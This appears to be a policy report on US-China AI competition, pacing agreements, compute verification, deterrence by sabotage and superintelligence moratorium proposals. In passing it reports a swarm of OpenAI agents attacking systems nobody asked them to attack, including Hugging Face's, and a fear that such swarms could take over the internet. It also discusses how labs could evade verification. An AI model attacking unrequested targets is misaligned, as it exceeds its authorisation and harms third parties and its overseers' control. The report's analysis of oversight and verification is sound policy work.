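The exact times depend on invented numbers, so the pattern is more useful. Companies that are only just worried enough to slow down need to catch cheating quickly, while more frightened ones can tolerate slower detection. When detection lags, joint racing also remains a possible equilibrium for evenly matched companies at every level of hazard, so even great fear doesn't guarantee that they will slow down.

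This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowing a rival's strength can make a race more dangerous. But in their model, teams choose a level of safety once and can't respond to each other, so a team that knows its rival's strength can work out how many precautions to drop to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies keep watching and responding to each other, so information also deters cheating.

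The two results suggest being careful about what rivals reveal. A government may hurry if it learns that a competitor is a month behind, especially if no agreement is in force. If it learns that the competitor has kept to an agreed limit, it has a reason to keep to the limit too. Inspectors could therefore report whether each side had complied without publishing how capable its models were.

The model also assumes that AI is harmless until a company deploys it. But the break-ins of summer 2026 happened during internal tests, so secret development can be dangerous as well as unfair. A company that took this into account would have less reason to race in secret.

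### What changes when the rivals are states

Fudenberg and Koh say only that their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. Pacing is easier for states in some ways. A company in the model loses only its future profits in a disaster, whereas a government could lose its population. A government should therefore be willing to slow down when the risk is lower.

Other differences between the model's companies and real states make cooperation harder. The race in the model never ends, so a company that falls behind earns less but is never defeated. If a government thinks the first state to build superintelligence could disarm all the others, threatening to speed up later gives it little protection, because a rival may have built superintelligence by then.

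States may also care more about relative power than companies do. Secretly getting ahead would be more rewarding for a state that loses more from a rival's progress than it gains from its own, which can happen in Catalini and colleagues' model but not in this one.

Differing beliefs are a problem here too. If Beijing put the hazard in the example above at only 1%, it would have no reason to keep pacing, however well each side could observe the other.

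Finally, companies in one country can accept the same auditors and answer to the same courts, but a state can put a laboratory under military secrecy, and nobody can order it to let inspectors in.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it does not provide for inspections. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme.

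Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. It grew to employ tens of thousands of people, and its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the truth, but the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and some other Western scientists found the official story plausible.

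Western governments learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The Soviet Union had signed the convention 17 years earlier. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Meselson's team visited Sverdlovsk that year and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

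The lack of inspections also made it hard for an honest state to prove its innocence. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their sites in December 1991. In 1981, the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins in South-East Asia. Meselson and others argued that the yellow spots cited as evidence were bee droppings, and the two governments had no agreed way to settle the dispute.

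Soviet officials knew their weapons could kill their own citizens, because it had happened in Sverdlovsk, but they continued their weapons program. The accident also shows that a government can hide such an event from people who might otherwise have been persuaded of the danger.

Governments began negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention in 1995. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose defence and commercial secrets. AI inspectors would face the same two objections, but a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is harder to disguise than a weapons laboratory, which can look like a vaccine plant.

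### What inspectors could check

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) concluded that governments don't yet have a dependable way to check compliance with AI agreements, but that the main powers could build one in a few years with a serious effort. Inspectors would need to check chips, data centres, training runs and software, each of which leaves different evidence.

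A few factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave and later visit data centres to look for missing ones. Timing a chip's reply to a signal from a computer at a known place can also help show where the chip is. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from that computer.

Chips already in use are harder to count. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand American AI chips into China in 2024. American export records also don't cover chips designed by Huawei, so inspectors would need the Chinese government's help to trace those.

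Satellites can spot a large data centre by its cooling equipment and power supply, but they can't measure it precisely. Cottier and Bye's upper estimate for Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia was almost four times their lower one. Satellites also can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

**Training runs.** Training a large model makes thousands of chips exchange data constantly, and devices attached to the cables between them could detect this. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what the chips were training. The chips would save occasional snapshots of the model, and the developer would keep records of the training data and code. Inspectors could then repeat randomly chosen stretches of training and compare the results with the snapshots. If a developer had falsified 5% of the stretches,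 checking 60 of them would catch the developer about 95% of the time.

This only works for chips that the inspectors know about. It also requires a computer that both governments trust to repeat the training without leaking the developer's secrets.

**Software.** A better algorithm lets a developer do more with the same chips, and satellites can't detect it. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer that kept to a fixed compute limit could, after two years, train a model that would originally have needed eight times as much compute. Anybody with access to a finished model can also copy it onto a few hard drives. To find secret research or copies, inspectors would rely heavily on interviews, whistleblower protections, and outside evaluators working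 inside companies.

| | Usable in 2026 | Not ready |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Production counts; location checks on chips whose owners cooperate | A complete register; tamper-proof devices that a rival state would trust |
| **Data centres** | Satellite detection of the largest sites | Reliable detection of small or disguised sites |
| **Training runs** | Company logs and auditors, where the company agrees | Devices and a shared computer for checking a rival state's training runs |
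| **Software** | Interviews and whistleblowers | Proof that no secret research or copies exist |

Today's tools could probably reveal a huge secret building programme, which would take a year or more to complete. They are much worse at detecting when a known data centre switches from serving customers to training a forbidden model, which its operators could do quickly. Pacing depends on catching that switch. The US-China incident channel doesn't help much, because it lets each government report accidents but not check what the other is training.

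### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July, employees of leading AI companies called for better tools of this kind in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. By mid-September it had 1,386 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement said that companies and countries were under pressure not to slow down alone and that the world lacked the means to coordinate a slowdown. It didn't call for an immediate one.

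Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further in September. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He proposed three steps:

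1. AI companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, as some bank regulators have.
2. Companies and governments in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Anthropic committed to the first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day that the industry should pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk also backed Amodei (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Altman said the shift towards safety would have a cost but be worth it (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*).

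OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of Altman's promise of employee-like access (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Competition law may also prevent companies from agreeing to slow down. Amodei wants the US government to grant a waiver (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

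Critics pointed out that Anthropic stood to gain from a slowdown. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race and preparing to go public, although he granted that Amodei's concern was genuine. Chinese officials have a similar reason for suspicion. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing could preserve "the United States' lead in AI", and he wants to keep the export controls on chips. A government that is behind may conclude that it is being asked to stay behind.

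### What Anthropic's delay achieved

On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, its CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic used the time mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

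The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls this probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continued in the meantime. The estimate comes from a model of future AI progress that nobody can yet test, but it shows why a delayed training run is a poor measure of restraint.

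Amodei also wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days. In the AI Futures Project's model, a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 (Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). Researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and neither waiting period would add close to that much time.

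A larger delay would probably require limits on the compute that companies use for research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that capping research on new capabilities at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, by a year. Each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they made AI more capable, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. In the paper's illustration, research on new capabilities falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, and more compute goes to customers and safety work.

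Dean and Larsen (2026) acknowledge in the full proposal that the basic version of this scheme isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra measures could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%. The scheme also covers companies, not states. For China to rely on it, an auditor Beijing trusted would need access to American companies, and the United States would want the same access in China.

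The United States might be able to slow AI development somewhat without China's agreement. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. That effect would shrink as Chinese companies came to depend more on their own research.

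Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree most about how much the United States can do alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also thinks the American advantage leaves room for reasonable precautions. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows. Even Amodei's extra year or two is longer than the four to nine months by which Chinese models trail. Unless China slowed down too, the United States would probably lose its lead before gaining that much time.

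## What kinds of cooperation are possible, and what each requires

The United States and China could cooperate on AI in ways that range from a warning line to a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Governments may accept a measure on weak evidence of danger if they give up little advantage by doing so. They need to be far more afraid, and to have far better verification, before they give up something that could decide who wins the race. The table lists six arrangements, starting with the one that requires each side to give up the least relative advantage.

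| Arrangement | Shared interest | Temptation to cheat | What the other side must check | Perceived risk it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning of serious incidents** | Neither mistakes an accident for an attack | Hide a secret or embarrassing failure | Very little | Low |
| **Exchanging testing methods** | Both find dangerous behaviour earlier | Keep the best tests and learn from the rival's | Nothing | Low |
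| **Keeping dangerous models from non-state actors** | Criminals and terrorists threaten both | Let friendly hackers use the models | Which models companies release, and how well they guard the rest | Moderate |
| **Human control of military decisions** | No software error starts a war | Let machines act when people are too slow | Software inside weapons and command systems | Low for nuclear launches, high for battlefield weapons |
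| **Limits on automated AI research** | AI doesn't improve faster than people can follow | Continue in secret and build a growing lead | What the chips in known data centres are doing | High |
| **Moratorium on superintelligence** | Nobody builds a system that nobody can control | Build it alone and win outright | Nearly all advanced chips, and research too | Very high |

### Warnings and shared tests

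A warning line works only if the person who answers it understands the problem. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, by mid-November, public statements about the new US-China incident channel still didn't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The two countries already have a hotline between their capitals and a defence telephone link. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a separate line for AI, with faster contact, technical experts, agreed procedures and more resilience. One of its example incidents is a group stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and spreading them around the world.

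Communication between governments in a crisis is most likely to fail because one of them stays silent. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. A government that has lost control of a secret model would have even more reason to say nothing, because a warning would reveal the project.

Regular meetings could make officials more willing to pick up the phone. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing forum that draws on the talks the two militaries have held on safety at sea since 1998. They conclude that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024.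 Either government could also break off an AI dialogue, probably when tensions made it most useful.

Sharing ways to test models would require little more of governments. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, note that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on satellite monitoring and inspection techniques during the Cold War. They suggest that American and Chinese experts compare methods of red teaming, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon. Each side can try the other's methods on its own models, so neither has to trust the other's claims that they work.

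People can also learn how to cause harm from a good test. For example, testers need to know which steps in making a pathogen are hard to find out whether a model could help someone make one. The two governments could share how they design and run tests while keeping the questions and results secret. The bigger worry is that officials will share only what their governments have already published.

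### Keeping dangerous models from criminals and terrorists

The United States and China each have an interest in the other's defences. MacCarthy and Schonander cite a warning that a cyberattack that shut down much of China's manufacturing could hurt the world economy as badly as Covid-19 did. They also cite an evaluation in which the Chinese open model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did.

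Tighter control of open models would burden some countries more than others. Almost all of China's models are open, and Chinese companies rely on that openness to win users at home and abroad. In their later Brookings article, MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see pressure to restrict open models as an attempt to hold back its companies. The United States has no such restrictions either, and its 2025 AI plan encourages open models. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest joint work on making open models safer, which remains an unsolved problem because users can remove the safeguards.

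An agreement's rules on open models would be easy to check, because anybody can download and test these models. It would be much harder to tell whether a laboratory was guarding its unreleased models properly, or whether an intelligence service was lending them to hackers it found useful. The agreement would probably fail over which models are too dangerous to release, since China would lose more from a strict rule. Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, so restricting it after that would have almost no effect.

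### Human control of military decisions

Both governments can promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches because each wants to do so regardless of what the other does. A similar promise is harder to make for battlefield weapons. If an enemy jams the radio link to a drone, the drone may be useless unless it can choose a target itself. An army that expects its opponent to let drones do this has a strong reason to allow it too.

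Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't easily see whether a person or an AI system will decide to fire them. A software update could remove the need for human approval, and another could restore it before an inspection. The most likely failure is therefore a vague promise that both armies keep in peacetime and drop in the first weeks of a war. Naming particular decisions in the promise would help. For example, the two governments could promise never to let an AI system order an attack on the other's nuclear command network.

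### Limits on automated AI research

Limits on automated research would slow the race itself, unlike the measures above. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss such a slowdown at their September talks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, proposes limiting the computing power that American companies use for AI research and then inviting China to join, according to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Going first would let the United States show China a working system, but China might prefer to catch up rather than join.

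Cheating on an agreement to slow AI development is especially tempting because the gains compound. Suppose two countries agree to advance at one unit a year, but one secretly lets its AI systems improve their successors, which doubles its speed every six months. After one year, the cheater has advanced 1.5 units and is half a year ahead. After two years, it has advanced 7.5 units and is five and a half years ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a secret racer's lead grows only in proportion to the time it goes unnoticed, so the model may understate how quickly inspectors would need to catch this kind of cheating.

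The rule would also have to distinguish an AI system that helps an engineer write code from one that plans and runs experiments on its own. Companies would have an incentive to describe their work as the permitted kind, and the agreement could break down in disputes over definitions. The rule isn't close to adoption. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI at the Shenzhen meeting in November.

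### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that doesn't trust its rival might still hold back if it expected an attack for going ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that any state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage it, and that the AI superpowers are already in this position.

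The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither nuclear power will attack because the other would retaliate. But MAIM threatens an attack on an AI project before it has harmed anyone, so it is more like bombing an unfinished reactor. A state could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, attack a data centre's power supply through the internet, and finally fire missiles at the data centre. To keep this from turning into a war, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain in advance how they would respond to a bid for AI dominance, build data centres far from cities, and allow some inspection.

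Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary moratorium could work, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a pause. They expect that, without a threat of force, each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. MAIM also has an advantage over most other forms of restraint, because each government only has to fear the other's victory and doesn't have to believe that AI could escape human control.

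Deterrence depends on four conditions.

**MAIM requires that rivals can see a bid for AI dominance coming.** In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that a government might miss a breakthrough, or mistake ordinary research for a bid and attack without cause. Defenders of MAIM can reply that spies don't need perfect information, and that AI companies are easier to penetrate than weapons laboratories. But the companies may become harder to penetrate, because they are improving their security to prevent model theft, and the same measures would keep out foreign spies.

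**The threat is credible.** Suppose a successful bid is worth *V*, a failed one costs *L*, and the rival has a probability *p* of stopping it. A government gains nothing by trying if

*p* ≥ *V*/(*V* + *L*)

If the harm from failure is half as large as the benefit of success, the rival needs at least a 67% chance of stopping the project. An 80% chance of noticing the project in time and an 80% chance of then attacking it successfully give only a 64% chance of stopping it. If the benefit is ten times the harm, the rival needs a 91% chance. Sabotage therefore has to be most reliable when governments think superintelligence would be most decisive.

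**Both sides need to know where the red line is.** AI improves in small steps, so there may be no clear moment when research becomes a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues focus on AI systems that do AI research without people. Such systems are easier to define than superintelligence, but companies can hand research over to AI gradually.

**Deterrence requires escalation to stay limited.** *Against racing to AGI* agrees that deterrence would discourage a race but warns that it risks military escalation. If data centres became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, which the paper calls dangerously unstable.

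The history of attacks on nuclear programmes gives limited support to MAIM. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later found that the raid pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger, secret weapons programme. In 1963 the Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear sites and raised the idea with Moscow, but it didn't attack, and China tested a bomb the following year. Washington held back even when China had no nuclear weapons, so a threat to bomb Chinese data centres today may not be very convincing.

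MAIM would also do little to stop both countries from approaching a danger together. If they advance at the same speed, neither is seeking dominance, so neither has a reason to attack. Each could prevent the other from gaining dominance, and both could still keep advancing until one lost control of its AI.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered their critics in a 2025 essay, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Deterrence may well be the best option if no agreement is possible, but it works better alongside one, because inspectors could reduce false alarms and a written limit would give both sides a clearer red line.

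### Proposals to stop superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The institute said more than 15,000 people had signed by 22 October, and its website later listed 134,015 signatures. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

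The signatures show that the idea appeals to people who agree on little else. But the statement doesn't name anyone to judge the scientific consensus or enforce the ban. Other groups have tried to fill in those details.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a halt that could last decades. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council and bring in other countries.

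The treaty bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Training DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. The treaty also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed in low-precision arithmetic would need about two years to reach the upper limit, above which the treaty bans training, but only about a week to reach the lower limit, above which training needs approval. A small, legal cluster could therefore train a model without the required approval. Inspectors would still have a good chance of catching the much larger projects that the treaty bans.

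Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, because better algorithms would steadily weaken any fixed limit on computing power. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research, so governments could monitor it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Enforcing the research restrictions would still be much more intrusive than counting chips.

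They admit that their plan would give up useful AI, end the American lead, risk leaking secrets and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also say governments don't yet have the will to adopt it, and propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures. A government would need to be very afraid of AI to accept the full treaty. In Roussel and colleagues' model of equal rivals, the rivals accepted a halt only if they rated the harm of a catastrophe at about 5.7 or more, compared with 1.6 for a mutual pause that still lets somebody win.

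**A controlled route to superintelligence.** The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, and Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) describes its aim as delaying superintelligence to 2040. The plan is a year-by-year story in which the United States makes good decisions and other countries follow their own interests. In the story, China agrees to a deal partly because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie, as a contributor to the plan explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

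Under the deal, the United States and China would track new chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres where each country can send auditors. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country hiding the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Companies would keep training models under a shared ceiling, which both governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

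Even with this slowdown, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to the interview summary *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

Researchers disagree about whether AI can safely help solve the alignment problem. Scher and colleagues think early human-level systems might be unsafe or not good enough at the research, while the AI Futures Project hopes strict security will make such systems usable. The AI Futures Project also worries that a long halt would not last. Astral Codex Ten gives two examples of agreements that didn't last, the New START nuclear treaty, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which the United States soon left.

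### What happens if a deal breaks down

Plan A pauses software improvements while the number of chips keeps growing, so its collapse could be very dangerous. Forethought, a research group that broadly sympathises with the plan, estimates in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. If every tenfold increase makes AI self-improvement five times faster, a process that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

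To discourage cheating, the plan would make each country's data centres easy for the other to destroy. The United States would put almost all of its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working without regular messages from the other.

Forethought doubts that a country would carry out its threat to destroy a cheater's data centres. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed its data centres, the United States could destroy China's in return. Each country would be left mainly with its stored chips, which the plan sets at the level that country held before the deal. China's computing power would fall from about 57% of America's to 10%. Retaliating would leave China further behind and wreck much of both economies, so its leaders might race instead.

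Forethought leans towards having governments start by halting chip production while letting software improve slowly, because they could add chips later but would find it hard to destroy existing ones. This would make AI progress less explosive if the agreement broke down. However, it could mean using smaller models whose reasoning is harder for people to follow, and it would let software advances leak to secret projects.

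Others doubt that Plan A is a complete agreement. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule but can't give it a reason to keep accepting the rule as its leaders and relative power change. The LessWrong essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has almost no procedures for making decisions. For example, if the United States wanted to raise the ceiling and China thought the next models were unsafe, the two governments would need a way to settle the disagreement before either lost patience.

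### Whether talks help or harm

Some American politicians doubt the value of even modest talks. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told Semafor after the May summit that a dialogue would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. Two other senators, Democrat Andy Kim and Republican James Lankford, were more open to talks, so the disagreement doesn't follow party lines.

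The danger of helping China catch up depends on what the two sides share. A warning that a model has escaped reveals little about how to build it, but Plan A would make new algorithms public and bring China close to the United States in computing power. Forethought worries that China could then win if the deal collapsed. Critics also fear that an agreement would slow only the honest side, as happened with the 1972 ban on biological weapons. That is a good argument against limits that nobody can check, but not against exchanging test methods, which slows neither side.

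People who support talks disagree about how much to attempt. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants an agreement that constrains China's AI development and places modest limits on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo favours a system for managing crises, with agreed red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals are too ambitious. They prefer what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, in which each government does what it already thinks sensible and tells the other about it.

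Parallel action can work for nuclear launch decisions or better testing, because neither government's choice depends on the other's. It can't solve a trust dilemma, in which each side will slow down only if the other does. Solving one requires each government to make its promise conditional on the other's.

Export controls make those promises harder to secure. A former American diplomat reports in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* that Chinese state media have accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. McGuire, who wants tighter controls, thinks they don't rule out cooperation on safety. Events in 2026 support his view for measures that require little sacrifice, since China accepted an incident channel while the United States refused to discuss chips. But a limit on AI research would require China to slow down while it was behind and short of chips.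 Beijing would probably want access to chips, or some other guarantee that it wouldn't stay behind, before agreeing.

Small agreements might make larger ones easier to reach. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. Through regular meetings, officials learn whom to call and what the other side means by terms such as "incident". Nuclear diplomacy also moved from the hotline and the partial test ban in 1963 to limits on missiles in 1972, although the Soviet Union's progress towards nuclear parity also helped bring about the missile limits.

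Small agreements can also take the place of larger ones. The 1963 test ban greatly reduced fallout, the danger that had most alarmed the public, and the United States then carried out more nuclear tests than it had before the treaty. An AI hotline could similarly make leaders look responsible while their companies raced on. This is less likely if the first agreement sets a date for the next step, because people can then see whether governments have missed it. The September agreement set a deadline for the next exchange of views but none for a limit on AI.

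### What other countries can do

A deal between the US and China wouldn't hold for long if other countries kept racing. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into a pause by the US alone, while the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up during a joint US-China pause. They expect most states to join an agreement in return for security and access to AI, and propose sanctions against those that refuse. According to Astral Codex Ten, countries other than the US and China couldn't do much with AI and would be little more than observers in Plan A.

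Countries that supply chips and the machines to make them could help enforce an agreement. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory they need. The Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments could help count chips as they leave the factory and cut off buyers that broke the agreement. They would have less influence over chips that China makes with its own equipment.

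A third AI power would also complicate any deal that depends on sabotage. Forethought points out that if Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. Neither country could then stop a European project alone, so the United States would have to trust China to do its share.

Smaller countries can develop verification before the great powers want it. In 1976, on Sweden's initiative, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientists to work out how countries could share earthquake data to detect underground nuclear tests. The group ran worldwide trials long before states signed a full test ban in 1996. Countries with AI expertise could do the same for data centre inspections by letting foreign inspectors practise at their facilities.

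Other countries can also keep American and Chinese experts talking when their governments aren't. Singapore brought researchers from both countries together in 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The network of AI safety institutes that several governments launched in November 2024 has been less useful for this because it left China out. Its members could invite Chinese testers to a joint exercise on a narrow subject, such as whether a model refuses to help make a biological weapon, without waiting for a broader agreement between the United States and China.
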